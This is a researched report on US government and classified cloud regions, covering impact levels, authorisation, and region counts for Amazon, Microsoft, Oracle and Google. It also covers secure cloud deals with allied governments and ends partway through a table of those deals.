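# Government cloud regions and classified data centres: how many exist, who builds them, and how much AI capacity they hold

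## What government cloud regions and classified data centres are

Commercial cloud companies run some of their data centres only for public agencies. Government regions hold sensitive but unclassified data, while classified regions hold data marked Secret or Top Secret and are normally air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or the provider's ordinary cloud. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell such facilities to the US government, and agencies now use them to run AI models as well as email and databases.

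"Concentrate" can mean three things here:

- the share of the world's AI computing power that sits in government facilities;
- the share of those facilities that a handful of suppliers hold;
- the power that one state gains by controlling them.

Later sections measure the government's share of AI chips, the concentration of its suppliers and the state's gain in power separately, because one can be low while another is high. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and government facilities hold 200,000 of them, all supplied by three companies. The government's share is only 1%, but it depends on three companies for all of its chips. These figures don't show how much power the state gains, because a modest number of chips working on intelligence that nobody else has may matter more than a large number answering customer-service queries.

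### Terms

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud computing services, in this report mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It sells capacity by cloud region, which is a group of data centres in one area that customers choose as a single location. Most large regions contain several availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres with its own power, cooling and network links, so the other zones keep running if one has a fire or a power cut. A company that announces three regions has therefore promised much more construction than one that announces three zones. Neither count measures how many computers the data centres hold.

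A trained AI model consists of its weights, numbers learned from data that determine how it responds. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes a very large number of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, can be done with far fewer. Because weights can be copied, a company can train a model in an ordinary data centre and install a copy in a classified one. Finding a frontier model in a Secret region therefore does not show that the model could have been trained there.

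Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) or as IT power. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, judged by peak calculation speed, so 10,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast at their peak make 25,000 H100e. This measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster trains large models. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computers. A site that draws 100 megawatts and spends 20 on cooling and other overheads has 80 megawatts of IT power. Press releases often give the site's total power, and treating that figure as IT power overstates the number of chips.

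### Four kinds of facility

The US Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL), using levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. The department's IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), originally had six levels, but its *Department of Defense (DoD) Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2015) merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 without renumbering the others.

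Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells all four kinds of facility, so it can illustrate each. The least restricted kind is the ordinary commercial cloud with approval for some government work. AWS's US East and US West regions, which are open to any paying customer, are approved at IL2. The next kind is a government region, such as AWS GovCloud (US), which is approved at IL4 and IL5. These levels cover controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs or health records, which is not secret but which agencies must protect by law or policy.

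A good deal of government AI use happens at this unclassified level, so a count of only classified facilities would leave it out. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform, handles data up to IL5. More than 1.3 million department personnel used the platform in its first five months, according to Pentagon figures in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

The Secret region is one level above the government region, and the Top Secret region is the highest level. US rules reserve the Secret label for information whose release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret for information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage. The AWS Secret Cloud is approved at IL6, and defence companies with the right clearances can also buy capacity there. AWS describes its Top Secret cloud as physically and network-isolated, with cleared US citizens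 supporting it around the clock and several availability zones spread over more than one region. AWS does not disclose how many data centres or chips the Top Secret cloud contains.

Another variant puts the cloud inside the customer's own building. Oracle (2026) sells the Oracle Cloud Isolated Region to defence and intelligence organisations in any country. The customer or a trusted partner runs it on the customer's own classified network, with about 50 staff at first. Oracle says it can take as little as 12 months to go from an empty floor to a working service, and that it offers more than 200 cloud services and clusters of AI chips for customers who want to train models. The smallest version occupies about 12 square metres. Oracle advises starting with two regions so that one can take over if the other fails, and a government that bought two of the smallest would have two "classified regions"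 in about 24 square metres. They would count the same as two multi-building Amazon regions, so the number of regions is a poor measure of size.

Google has a comparable product, Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can install without any link to the internet or to Google. Google announced IL6 authorisation for it and for a smaller air-gapped appliance (Palmer, 2025). Google already held IL5 and Top Secret accreditations.

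### What separates them from the ordinary cloud

The buildings and hardware, the network, and the staff can each be separate. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) contains the current rules for defence work, and they become stricter with each level.

| Level | Data | Who may share the hardware | Network | Provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or of low sensitivity | Any customer | Public internet | No citizenship limit |
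| IL4 | Controlled unclassified | Government and some commercial customers, behind strong software barriers | Defence's unclassified network, or the customer's own link | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including national security systems | Federal agencies and those working for them | As IL4 | As IL4 |
| IL6 | Up to Secret | Federal agencies and those working for them, on dedicated equipment in a building approved for classified work | Secret networks | US citizens with clearances |

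Cloud providers normally use software to divide each physical server among several customers, a technique called virtualisation. A flaw in that software, or in the systems that manage it, could give one customer access to another's data. DISA also raises a legal concern that if the police seize a private customer's files, they may take defence data stored on the same disks. Giving federal agencies their own servers and disks deals with both problems where outside customers are concerned. Software separation is enough between one agency and another, even at IL6.

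Separate buildings are less common than the phrase "government region" suggests. DISA's separation rules cover the physical space only at IL6. Below that level, government servers can stand in the same hall as commercial ones. Under certain conditions, the department will even treat a cage, a room or a set of locked cabinets in a commercial data centre as its own premises. At IL6, the building must have approval for data at least as sensitive as anything it will hold. This keeps uncleared people, who could otherwise steal a disk or attach a device, away from the machines.

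An IL5 approval does not prove that a separate government region exists, and counting one for each approval is a common mistake. In its general discussion, DISA accepts software separation from non-defence customers at IL2, IL4 and IL5. But its specific rules for IL5 require physical separation from everyone outside the federal government, and it notes that those rules are under review. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists approvals at IL2, IL4 and IL5 for Google's cloud on condition that customers use Assured Workloads, a set of controls that restricts where and how their work runs.

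Network separation is meant to stop remote attackers from reaching the systems and to stop data from leaking out. At the unclassified levels, the separation is partial. Defence users reach IL4 and IL5 services through NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, but DISA notes that commercial clouds at these levels are also accessible from the internet. An IL6 service is a closed environment that contains its own processing, storage and management tools. Users connect over SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, or other approved circuits, so the region can serve Secret-level users in many places while remaining air-gapped from the public internet. Anything new, such as a software patch or a model's weights, has to cross the gap. Oracle's update packages, for example, travel through a cross-domain solution, a guarded gateway between networks of different sensitivity, or reach the operators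 by a separate route.

Staff separation guards against administrators at the provider who may be dishonest or under pressure from a foreign government, a threat that walls and firewalls can't address. IL6 requires citizenship and at least the background investigation used for a Secret clearance. At least five of the provider's people must have passed the deeper investigation used for a Top Secret clearance. Cleaners who enter the server rooms need an investigation or an escort. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025), the companion guide for defence customers, also calls for stored data to be encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. This limits what a rogue administrator can read from a disk, but does much less to protect data that a running AI model has in memory, which is normally unencrypted.

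Providers' compliance pages can be unreliable because they go out of date. Microsoft's IL5 page still describes staff access as limited to US citizens, although DISA now also admits other US persons. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* quotes a rule that an IL6 cloud may connect "only to SIPRNet", which is narrower than DISA's current wording.

### Who authorises what

Authorisation is a government body's formal decision that a facility or service may handle data of a given sensitivity. Civilian agencies begin with FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which sets security standards for cloud services across the federal government. An accredited outside firm typically tests whether a service meets those standards, and agencies share the results so that each doesn't have to assess the service from scratch.

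In 2026, FedRAMP began granting "certification" instead of "authorization" and replaced its Low, Moderate and High impact levels with four classes, A to D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Class A is a transitional class for providers that plan to reach a higher one. Many documents, including DISA's 2025 guides, still use the old terms, which can cause confusion because FedRAMP's impact levels were never the same as the Defense Department's. A service that met FedRAMP's High baseline did not automatically gain the Defense Department's IL5 or IL6.

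Defence adds its own process on top of FedRAMP. A service that has passed FedRAMP at Moderate or High qualifies automatically at IL2. For IL4 and above, the steps are as follows.

1. Some part of the Defense Department sponsors the provider's application.
2. An accredited assessor tests the service against the FedRAMP baseline and the department's additional requirements.
3. DISA's assessors review the findings, and a DISA official decides whether to grant a provisional authorisation. For an IL6 service outside the department's own premises, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must also clear the facility.
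4. The customer's own authorising official examines the particular system that the customer wants to run there and grants, or refuses, an authority to operate (ATO).

The third and fourth steps are easy to confuse. A provisional authorisation means the cloud service is secure enough to be offered at a certain level, while an ATO means one agency has accepted the risk of running one system on it. A provider can hold a provisional authorisation even if no agency has put an AI model on the service yet.

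DISA grants a provisional authorisation to a named service, not to a building or a whole company. The list of authorised services on the department's cybersecurity website (DoD Cyber Exchange, 2025) has three entries for two clouds: GovCloud at IL4 and again at IL5, and the AWS Secret Region at IL6. The list also includes software companies such as Appian, and DISA's rules let a software company build its service on another provider's authorised cloud. Adding up the entries would therefore overstate the number of facilities, perhaps by a lot.

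Providers must give their government customers an up-to-date list of every place where data might be stored, but DISA does not require them to publish it, so the public cannot simply look up the buildings.

Intelligence agencies follow two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The one for computer systems is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503. Its current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, signed in October 2024, describes an authorisation as a decision to "explicitly accept a defined level of risk" in running a system. The official who makes this decision must be a government employee and approve each system separately on each "security fabric", such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. Other intelligence agencies are then supposed to accept the security assessment without repeating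 the tests, as far as is practical.

ICD 503 applies to networks at every classification level, so a facility described as "ICD 503 authorised" is not necessarily Top Secret. AWS, for example, claims compliance with the directive for both its Secret and Top Secret clouds.

ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705, 2010) allows agencies and contractors to process, store or discuss sensitive compartmented information only in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF. Compartmented information is intelligence that only people admitted to a particular compartment may see, whatever their clearance. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) describes a finished SCIF as in effect a Faraday cage, an enclosure that keeps radio emissions from escaping, so that nobody outside can reconstruct what the equipment inside is doing.

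A SCIF need not be a data centre. Most people who work in one are in a secured office or meeting room. Fisher puts the number of secure areas in the private sector at over ten thousand, but that figure includes less strictly protected defence areas and is almost no guide to computing capacity. The directive requires the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, to keep an inventory of SCIFs, so the government has a count, but the inventory is not public.

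A data centre must also be accredited before it can hold compartmented data. Holland & Knight's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025) puts the typical accreditation time at 12 to 18 months, possibly longer now that tougher shielding standards have raised demand. An announced Top Secret data centre could therefore stand complete for a year before it holds any such data.

### Is there an "IL7"?

News reports often use "IL7" for Top Secret cloud services, and the Pentagon uses the term too. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments". DefenseScoop described IL7 as the level for Top Secret and other highly sensitive information.

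DISA's guide does not define IL7. It stops at IL6 and leaves missions above Secret to other department policies, as the 2015 edition did. The Pentagon does use the term "IL7", but no published standard defines it, so a reader cannot check a claim of "IL7 authorisation" against a list of requirements, as they can for IL6. An ICD 503 authorisation on the Top Secret fabric, together with an ICD 705 accreditation, is better evidence of a Top Secret facility. Microsoft reports both for Azure Government Top Secret.

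### A test for any announced facility

Five questions will place most facilities, and they work best in this order.

1. **Who may use it?** If any paying customer can, it is ordinary cloud, whatever approvals it holds. If only agencies and approved contractors can, it is at least a government region.
2. **Which network does it join?** A link to the internet or to NIPRNet points to unclassified work. SIPRNet means Secret.
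3. **Who staffs it?** Cleared citizens on the provider's payroll suggest a classified region. The customer's own staff suggest the variant installed on the customer's premises.
4. **Who owns it?** The land, the building, the servers and the software may have different owners, and the answer matters later for measuring dependence on suppliers.
5. **What authorisation does it hold?** The useful answer names the service, the level and the body that granted it. "Built to IL6 standards" is not an authorisation.

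Azure Government Secret clearly qualifies as a set of Secret cloud regions. Microsoft describes three dedicated regions more than 500 miles apart, which serve federal civilian, defence and intelligence agencies and their partners at the Secret level. It says the service connects directly to classified networks and is operated by cleared US citizens. The service has a provisional authorisation at IL6, an ICD 503 authorisation and facilities that meet ICD 705. Microsoft did not say in its announcement whether it owns or leases the buildings, and the number of AI chips inside is unknown.

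In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks, but the announcement adds no new facilities to the count. The users are clear enough, and "IL6 and IL7" indicates Secret and Top Secret networks, but the department named no site, operator or owner. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, a mixture of model developers, cloud providers and a chipmaker. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had authorisation yet, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

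## Counting the regions built for American agencies

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have named 19 regions that they built for American agencies: 12 for unclassified work, five for Secret data and two for Top Secret. Microsoft and Oracle also have classified regions that they don't list individually, probably at least four. The count excludes Google, which holds authorisations at the same levels but publishes no list of dedicated government regions. It also excludes newer entrants such as CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips.

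### Counting rules

A region counts once, however many buildings or availability zones it has. When AWS (2018) opened GovCloud (US-East) with three availability zones, it counted it as one region, its 19th worldwide. Oracle's two US government regions each have a single "availability domain", Oracle's term for roughly the same thing as an availability zone. Counting zones would therefore give a higher number for that one Amazon region than for both of Oracle's combined. Counting buildings would be better than counting regions or zones, but none of these companies publishes a building count for its government clouds.

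Each region also has three dates, which can be many months apart: when the provider announces it, when it receives its authorisation and when customers can first use it. The main count should include only regions that customers can already use. Headlines are a poor guide to whether a region is open, because providers and journalists use "launch" for any of the three events. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025), published in June, reported that Amazon intended to have the region live by the end of the year. AWS (2025) announced that the region was available on 22 October.

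If a provider writes "regions" without giving a number, the number is unknown, though the plural normally means at least two. Entering zero would make a provider that withholds its number appear to have the fewest regions.

The last step is to check the result against the provider's current region list, since regions can disappear. These lists have their own problems, which differ by company.

### Amazon, a worked example

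Amazon has opened six regions for American agencies, two each for GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret. It opened GovCloud (US-West) in 2011, Top Secret-East in 2014, its first Secret region in 2017, GovCloud (US-East) on 12 November 2018, Top Secret-West in 2021 and Secret-West on 22 October 2025. The first three dates come from Amazon's announcement of its plan to spend up to $50 billion on government AI capacity, and the last three come from separate announcements.

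The second region at each level came seven or eight years after the first. AWS says its two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart so that customers can keep working if one fails and can store data close to their users. Some of the capacity in a pair is therefore likely duplicate or standby, so two regions don't necessarily do twice the work of one.

Amazon's classified regions are harder to check against a current list than its ordinary ones. The best public evidence is in Amazon's documentation for programmers, who have to tell its software which region to use. AWS's *Class Region* lists the codes they can choose from. It includes the two GovCloud codes and six codes for isolated regions in the United States, although Amazon has announced only four classified regions.

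Four of the six codes are fairly easy to match to regions. *AWS*, a bug report from the software company Red Hat, labels us-isob-east-1 "SC2S" and us-iso-west-1 "TC2S", which fits Secret and Top Secret. The east and west "isob" codes then correspond to the two Secret regions, and the "iso" codes to the two Top Secret ones.

The remaining two are us-isof-east-1 and us-isof-south-1. An older AWS list for its storage service labels them "California" and "Alpine" and gives them web addresses ending in ic.gov, the domain of the US intelligence community. The list gives no classification level, opening date or status. They could be working regions that Amazon has never announced, or they could still be under construction, since a code can enter the software before customers can use the region. The count therefore stays at six, with these two codes marked separately as unknown.

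Counting regions from these lists can give a total that is too low or too high. The older list has no code for Secret-West, which is open, so a missing code doesn't prove that a region doesn't exist. Searching the newer list for "ISO" returns 11 entries, but only six are the American codes. One is for a European region, and four are "global" entries that don't refer to a particular place.

### Microsoft

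An early announcement can distort a region count for a long time, as Microsoft's unclassified regions show. In October 2016 a Microsoft executive said the company "has a total of six dedicated regions for government customers", according to eWeek's *Microsoft Adds Two New Azure Government Cloud Data Centers* (2016). Only two were open at the time, in Virginia and Iowa. Microsoft planned to preview a version for the Defense Department that November and open regions in Arizona and Texas in 2017.

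Microsoft had six Azure Government regions by July 2017. Route Fifty's *Microsoft adds Azure Government cloud regions* (2017) lists Virginia, Iowa, Arizona, Texas and two defence-only regions, US DoD East and US DoD Central. Microsoft no longer lists Iowa, which leaves five unclassified government regions.

Microsoft's *Azure regions list* covers only the public cloud. Microsoft's government regions appear instead in a footnote to the Azure geographies page. That footnote covers regions where Azure is "available or coming soon", so an entry there doesn't prove that a region has opened. There is other evidence for each of the five unclassified regions.

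The number of Secret regions is less clear, but the safest count is three, with a possible fourth. In April 2019 Microsoft had two in private preview, open to selected customers before accreditation. It announced a third when it received its IL6 authorisation, and its current list also has three: US Sec East, US Sec West and US Sec West Central. In late 2025, however, Microsoft referred to a Secret region "launched earlier this year". This may have been the third region going into full service, or a fourth that isn't on the list.

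Dates matter most when counting Top Secret regions. *Microsoft Launches Top Secret Cloud Service; Tom Keane Quoted* (Sybert, 2020) reported in December 2020 that Microsoft had developed the service but was still working with the government on accreditation. Microsoft had finished building the regions by then, but they did not become generally available until about eight months later, in August 2021, according to *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2021).

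The number of top secret Azure regions is unknown. Microsoft refers to "multiple geographically separate regions", which can reasonably be read as at least two, but it gives no number or locations and includes none of them on its region list. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft launches top secret Azure cloud region for US intelligence community* describes a single region, although it quotes Microsoft on its "new air-gapped regions".

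### Oracle

Oracle lists five named regions in two separate unclassified clouds. The US Government Cloud has two, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Phoenix, Arizona, and the US Defense Cloud has three, in Ashburn, Chicago and Phoenix. Oracle's *Government Region Availability* lists the same five.

Oracle's government and defence clouds have five regions in three cities, with two each in Ashburn and Phoenix. Regions in the same city count separately because Oracle keeps the two clouds apart, so a customer can't use a government cloud account in the defence regions. Whether the two Ashburn regions share a building or campus is unknown.

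The region codes can be misleading too. Oracle's government region in Ashburn has the code us-langley-1, while us-gov-ashburn-1 belongs to the Defense Department region in the same place. A search of Oracle's codes for "gov" would find all three Defense Department regions and miss both government regions.

Oracle's National Security Regions are air-gapped and handle classified work for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Oracle (2022) announced in February 2022 that the Defense Department had authorised them for Top Secret work, including some of the Air Force's most sensitive data. Oracle now says they are also authorised at IL6.

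Oracle doesn't disclose how many classified regions it has for American agencies. It says it builds each one to the requirements "specific to the classification level", and it offers both Secret and Top Secret. That suggests at least one region for each level, so the estimated minimum is two.

### Why Google's figure is not comparable

Google uses its ordinary cloud regions for unclassified government work and applies software controls to them, rather than building separate government regions. Its count of dedicated regions for this work is therefore zero.

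For classified work, Google sells Google Distributed Cloud, which is more a product than a set of fixed regions. Google's Leigh Palmer says it can run in Google's own data centres or in "forward deployed locations", meaning close to military operations. The smaller appliance fits in a rugged case. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the software services that the IL6 authorisation covers but names no regions. Google has not disclosed how many installations it has, and a total could count a large data hall and an appliance on a ship as one installation each.

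The authorisations can be dated. Washington Technology's *Google is now authorized to host classified data in the cloud* (2024) reports that in April 2024 Google received approval for Top Secret and Secret work for the intelligence agencies, but only for Top Secret work for the Defense Department. The Defense Department approved Google for Secret data, IL6, 13 months later. Similarly, when Oracle announced its Top Secret authorisation in 2022, its list of earlier accreditations went no higher than IL5. A Top Secret authorisation therefore doesn't show that a provider could already take the Defense Department's Secret work, and the two levels need separate rows.

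### The inventory

The table lists only open regions. "Disclosed" means the provider has published the number or the names, and "estimated" means the figure is inferred from what the provider has published.

| Provider | Level | Number of regions | Year opened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Unclassified, up to IL5 | 2 (disclosed) | 2011, 2018 | AWS; Amazon |
| Amazon | Secret | 2 (disclosed) | 2017, 2025 | AWS; Amazon |
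| Amazon | Top Secret | 2 (disclosed) | 2014, 2021 | AWS |
| Amazon | Unknown (two "isof" codes) | Unknown | Unknown | AWS |
| Microsoft | Unclassified, up to IL5 | 3 (disclosed) | Virginia by 2016; Arizona and Texas in 2017 | Microsoft; Route Fifty |
| Microsoft | Unclassified, IL5, defence only | 2 (disclosed) | By July 2017 | Microsoft; Route Fifty |
| Microsoft | Secret | 3 (disclosed), possibly 4 | Two in preview in 2019; third unclear | Microsoft; Microsoft |
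| Microsoft | Top Secret | At least 2 (estimated) | 2021 | Microsoft; Redmond Channel Partner |
| Oracle | Unclassified, IL4 | 2 (disclosed) | Not on Oracle's lists | Oracle |
| Oracle | Unclassified, IL5, defence | 3 (disclosed) | Not on Oracle's lists | Oracle |
| Oracle | Secret and Top Secret | At least 2 (estimated) | Top Secret authorised in 2022; Secret unclear | Oracle; Oracle |
| Google | Unclassified, up to IL5 | No dedicated regions | Not applicable | Previous section |
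| Google | Secret and Top Secret | Unknown number of installations | Authorised in 2024 and 2025 | Washington Technology; Palmer |

The disclosed figures add up to 19. Adding the two estimates gives a minimum of 23, which excludes any fourth Microsoft Secret region, the two unexplained Amazon codes and anything from Google.

Microsoft has eight of the 19 named regions, Amazon six and Oracle five. These counts don't measure market share, because they depend partly on how each company divides its customers among regions. Microsoft and Oracle run separate unclassified regions for the Defense Department, while Amazon serves defence and civilian customers from the same two GovCloud regions.

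### Who uses them

Five of the 19 regions are mainly for defence: Microsoft's two DoD regions and Oracle's three. Microsoft reserves its two for the Defense Department, which can also use the company's other three unclassified regions. Microsoft lists 150 services with IL5 authorisation in those three, compared with 60 in the DoD regions. A defence office that wants a newer service may therefore share a region with civilian agencies, in which case the capacity of the DoD regions would understate how much the department uses.

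The other seven unclassified regions serve a wide range of customers. Microsoft admits federal, state and local agencies and their partners. Oracle describes its government cloud as serving federal civilian, state and local agencies. Amazon's GovCloud also accepts companies in highly regulated industries that may have no government contract, according to All Things Distributed's *Expanding the Cloud* (2018). Some of GovCloud's computing power therefore serves private companies, so counting all of it as government capacity would give too high a figure.

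The users of the classified regions are even harder to separate. Microsoft opened its Secret regions to civilian, defence and intelligence agencies. Amazon's Top Secret regions serve defence, intelligence and other national security customers, and Oracle's National Security Regions serve defence and intelligence. None of the named regions is only for intelligence agencies, although the regions behind the two unexplained Amazon codes might be, given their addresses. No classified region is only for civilian agencies.

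We can count the regions available to the intelligence agencies, but we cannot tell how much of any region they use, because no provider publishes a breakdown of its classified customers.

### How access widened in 2026

Three announcements in 2026 brought new users into classified clouds. None of them named a new region.

The first came from Oracle, which in March announced an isolated cloud for defence contractors inside its existing National Security Regions (Oracle, 2026). Several contractors working on the same classified programme can share it, and Oracle says they will have access to leading AI models there. At the time of the announcement, outside assessors were still reviewing the service and testers were still trying to break into it. Oracle expected provisional authorisation for Secret work by summer 2026, with Top Secret to follow. Without confirmation that DISA granted the authorisation,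 the service belongs under "announced".

Amazon's equivalent, AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, was further along. It became generally available in June, with an IL6 provisional authorisation already in place. The service is for classified work that contractors own and run themselves, which they have generally had to keep on servers in their own secure buildings. It is open to defence companies, and to federally funded research centres and university laboratories that do classified work. Each customer first needs approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which already oversees contractors' own classified systems, and then connects over a private network link from its existing secure site.

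Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* calls the service a first for the defence industry. Northrop Grumman, which makes military aircraft and missiles, was the first to move classified work onto it. Amazon says customers can set up a new classified environment in days, where buying and installing their own hardware would take months. That is a sales claim, and approval takes additional time.

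The service runs in Secret-East, the region that Amazon opened in 2017, so it doesn't change the count of regions. Each programme that moves to it replaces servers in a contractor's own building with capacity that Amazon controls. Contractors come to depend more on the region as a result, but the inventory doesn't show this.

The third announcement came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. On 30 June it announced a cloud environment, set up with AWS, for data that is both Secret and "Restricted Data", a legal category that covers the design and production of nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). An ordinary Secret authorisation is not enough for this information. The NNSA says its environment is the first cloud authorised to process such data across the whole organisation.

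The environment connects the laboratories, factories and other sites that design and produce the weapons, and gives them shared tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research.

The NNSA didn't say which region hosts the environment. It could be one of Amazon's two Secret regions or separate equipment somewhere else, so this count lists the location as unknown and adds no region. The NNSA is also hard to classify as a defence, intelligence or civilian user, because it builds warheads but belongs to the Energy Department, which is a civilian department.

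### How six regions become eleven

Suppose a researcher builds a spreadsheet of Amazon's government regions from news stories, adding a row for every announcement. The correct total is six. The errors might go like this:

1. Secret-West gets one row for the announcement in June 2025 and another for the opening in October, which adds one.
2. GovCloud (US-East) goes in as three regions because it has three availability zones, which adds two.
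3. AWS Secret Cloud for Industry goes in as a new Secret region, which adds one.
4. The NNSA environment goes in as another, which adds one more.

The total is now 11, almost double the true figure, and each mistake is easy to make. Counting the two unexplained codes as confirmed regions would raise the total to 13. The error is largest at the Secret level, where the spreadsheet lists five regions instead of two.

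Microsoft's announcements could also be miscounted as new regions. In late 2025 the company said it would add three availability zones to US Gov Arizona, an existing region, in early 2026. On its *Azure Government* blog, Microsoft announced newer Nvidia chips for the Secret and Top Secret clouds in December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model for the same clouds a month later. Those additions may do more for the government's AI capacity than a new region of ordinary servers would, but they belong in an estimate of computing power rather than a count of regions.

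Careless counts can also be too low. A researcher who used Microsoft's public-cloud list, took the "region" in Computer Weekly's headline literally and omitted Oracle's classified regions would count one Microsoft region and five Oracle regions. Microsoft has at least ten, and Oracle has at least seven.

The simplest safeguard against double counting is to check for a new region name before adding a row. Secret-West had a new region name. AWS Secret Cloud for Industry is also a new name, but it refers to a service that Amazon says is available in Secret-East, so it doesn't get its own row.

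## Counting the facilities built for other governments

Amazon, Google and Oracle also build secure clouds for American allies. At least seven deals are public: two each in Australia and Britain, and one each with the German armed forces, NATO and Singapore. Japan is choosing a supplier for an eighth. These deals belong on a separate list from the 19 open regions for American agencies because the announcements describe contracts and plans rather than clouds customers could already use.

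The deals differ in who owns the building, who operates the cloud and whether it is air-gapped. Ownership and operation matter more abroad than in the United States, because an allied government has to consider a possible dispute with the US government as well as with the supplier.

### Clouds that the supplier runs

Australia's Top Secret cloud, which will serve the country's defence and intelligence agencies, is the largest of these deals with an official price. *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*, a July 2024 press release from the Prime Minister, put the cost at A$2 billion or more over ten years. That covers running the cloud as well as building it, so it is a poor guide to how much hardware Australia will get.

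Amazon will build and run Australia's top-secret cloud, according to iTnews' *Australian government signs AWS to deliver $2bn top-secret cloud*. Brookes reports in *AWS to build govt’s $2bn Top Secret cloud* that the data will sit in Amazon's own facilities and that Amazon's main rival for the work withdrew in 2022. Tech Monitor mentions three new data centres at undisclosed locations. They could be three availability zones in one region or three separate regions, so the cloud has a single entry in the list.

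The Australian government plans to open its Top Secret cloud in 2027. Brookes reports in *Australia's Top Secret cloud and the battle for sovereignty* that experts have questioned both that date and whether Australia has enough people with security clearances to build and run it.

In September 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to provide Britain's Ministry of Defence with an air-gapped cloud. Google is hiring a dedicated team in Britain to manage it, and says the data will stay on British territory under the ministry's direct control. In the announcement, Google didn't give an opening date or say who owns the data centres.

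Much less is public about the cloud that Amazon agreed in 2021 to provide for Britain's three intelligence agencies, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6. The data will stay in Britain, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host top-secret material*. SecurityWeek, citing the Financial Times, says outside experts estimate the price at £500 million to £1 billion. It also reports that Amazon will have no access to the data, and that GCHQ had wanted a British supplier but found none with the same capability.

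The cloud's current status and the owner of its buildings are unknown. Amazon's list of isolated region codes includes one European entry, which could belong to this contract, but the list doesn't link the two.

### Clouds in the customer's own buildings

The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, will host Google's air-gapped cloud in their own data centres. BWI, an IT company owned by the federal government, will set up two physically separate installations by the end of 2027, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Google and BWI haven't disclosed the cost, but heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr* describes a ten-year deal worth hundreds of millions of euros.

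The installations will process "open and protected data" and run the SAP software that the Bundeswehr uses for logistics and administration. They are air-gapped, but they shouldn't be counted as classified regions without evidence that they will hold Secret data.

Oracle also installs its isolated regions on the customer's premises. It trains the customer's operators to the same standard as its own staff and offers on-call help with problems they can't solve. Singapore's defence technology agency has chosen an isolated region for the country's armed forces. The region's price, location and opening date are unknown, as is the number of isolated regions Oracle has sold worldwide.

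### Deals with few public details

In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a "multi-million-dollar" contract with NATO's communications agency for an air-gapped cloud. It is for the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where the alliance studies the lessons of Russia's war against Ukraine. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the cloud will handle classified work and include Google's Gemini AI models. It is unknown who will operate the cloud.

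Australia's second deal is with Google. In December 2025, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed a multi-year standing offer, which sets the terms for future orders of air-gapped cloud services. It said the details would remain "strictly confidential", so it is unclear whether the deal will lead to one installation or dozens.

The same department also had to build its own cloud after a plan to use a hyperscaler's service for secret data fell through, and this work delayed a large data programme, according to iTnews' *OneDefence Data program to miss June delivery*. A list compiled from suppliers' announcements would miss facilities like this one.

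By July 2026, Japan had not decided who would build its air-gapped government cloud. Oracle was ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Japan could still divide the work among several suppliers. The US has pressed Japan for years to improve its defences against Chinese hacking, and a secure cloud would let the US share more secrets with Japan.

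In the table, "estimated" marks an inference from the published details.

| Customer | Supplier | Owner of building | Operator | Air-gapped | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, defence and intelligence | Amazon | Amazon (estimated) | Amazon | Yes (estimated) | At least A$2 billion over ten years | Opening planned for 2027 |
| Australia, defence | Google | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Undisclosed | Standing offer, December 2025 |
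| Britain, intelligence | Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | £500 million to £1 billion (estimated) | Contract from 2021; present status unknown |
| Britain, defence | Google | Unknown | Google team in Britain | Yes | £400 million | Contract announced September 2025 |
| Germany, armed forces | Google | Bundeswehr | BWI (estimated) | Yes | Hundreds of millions of euros (press report) | Two installations due by end of 2027 |
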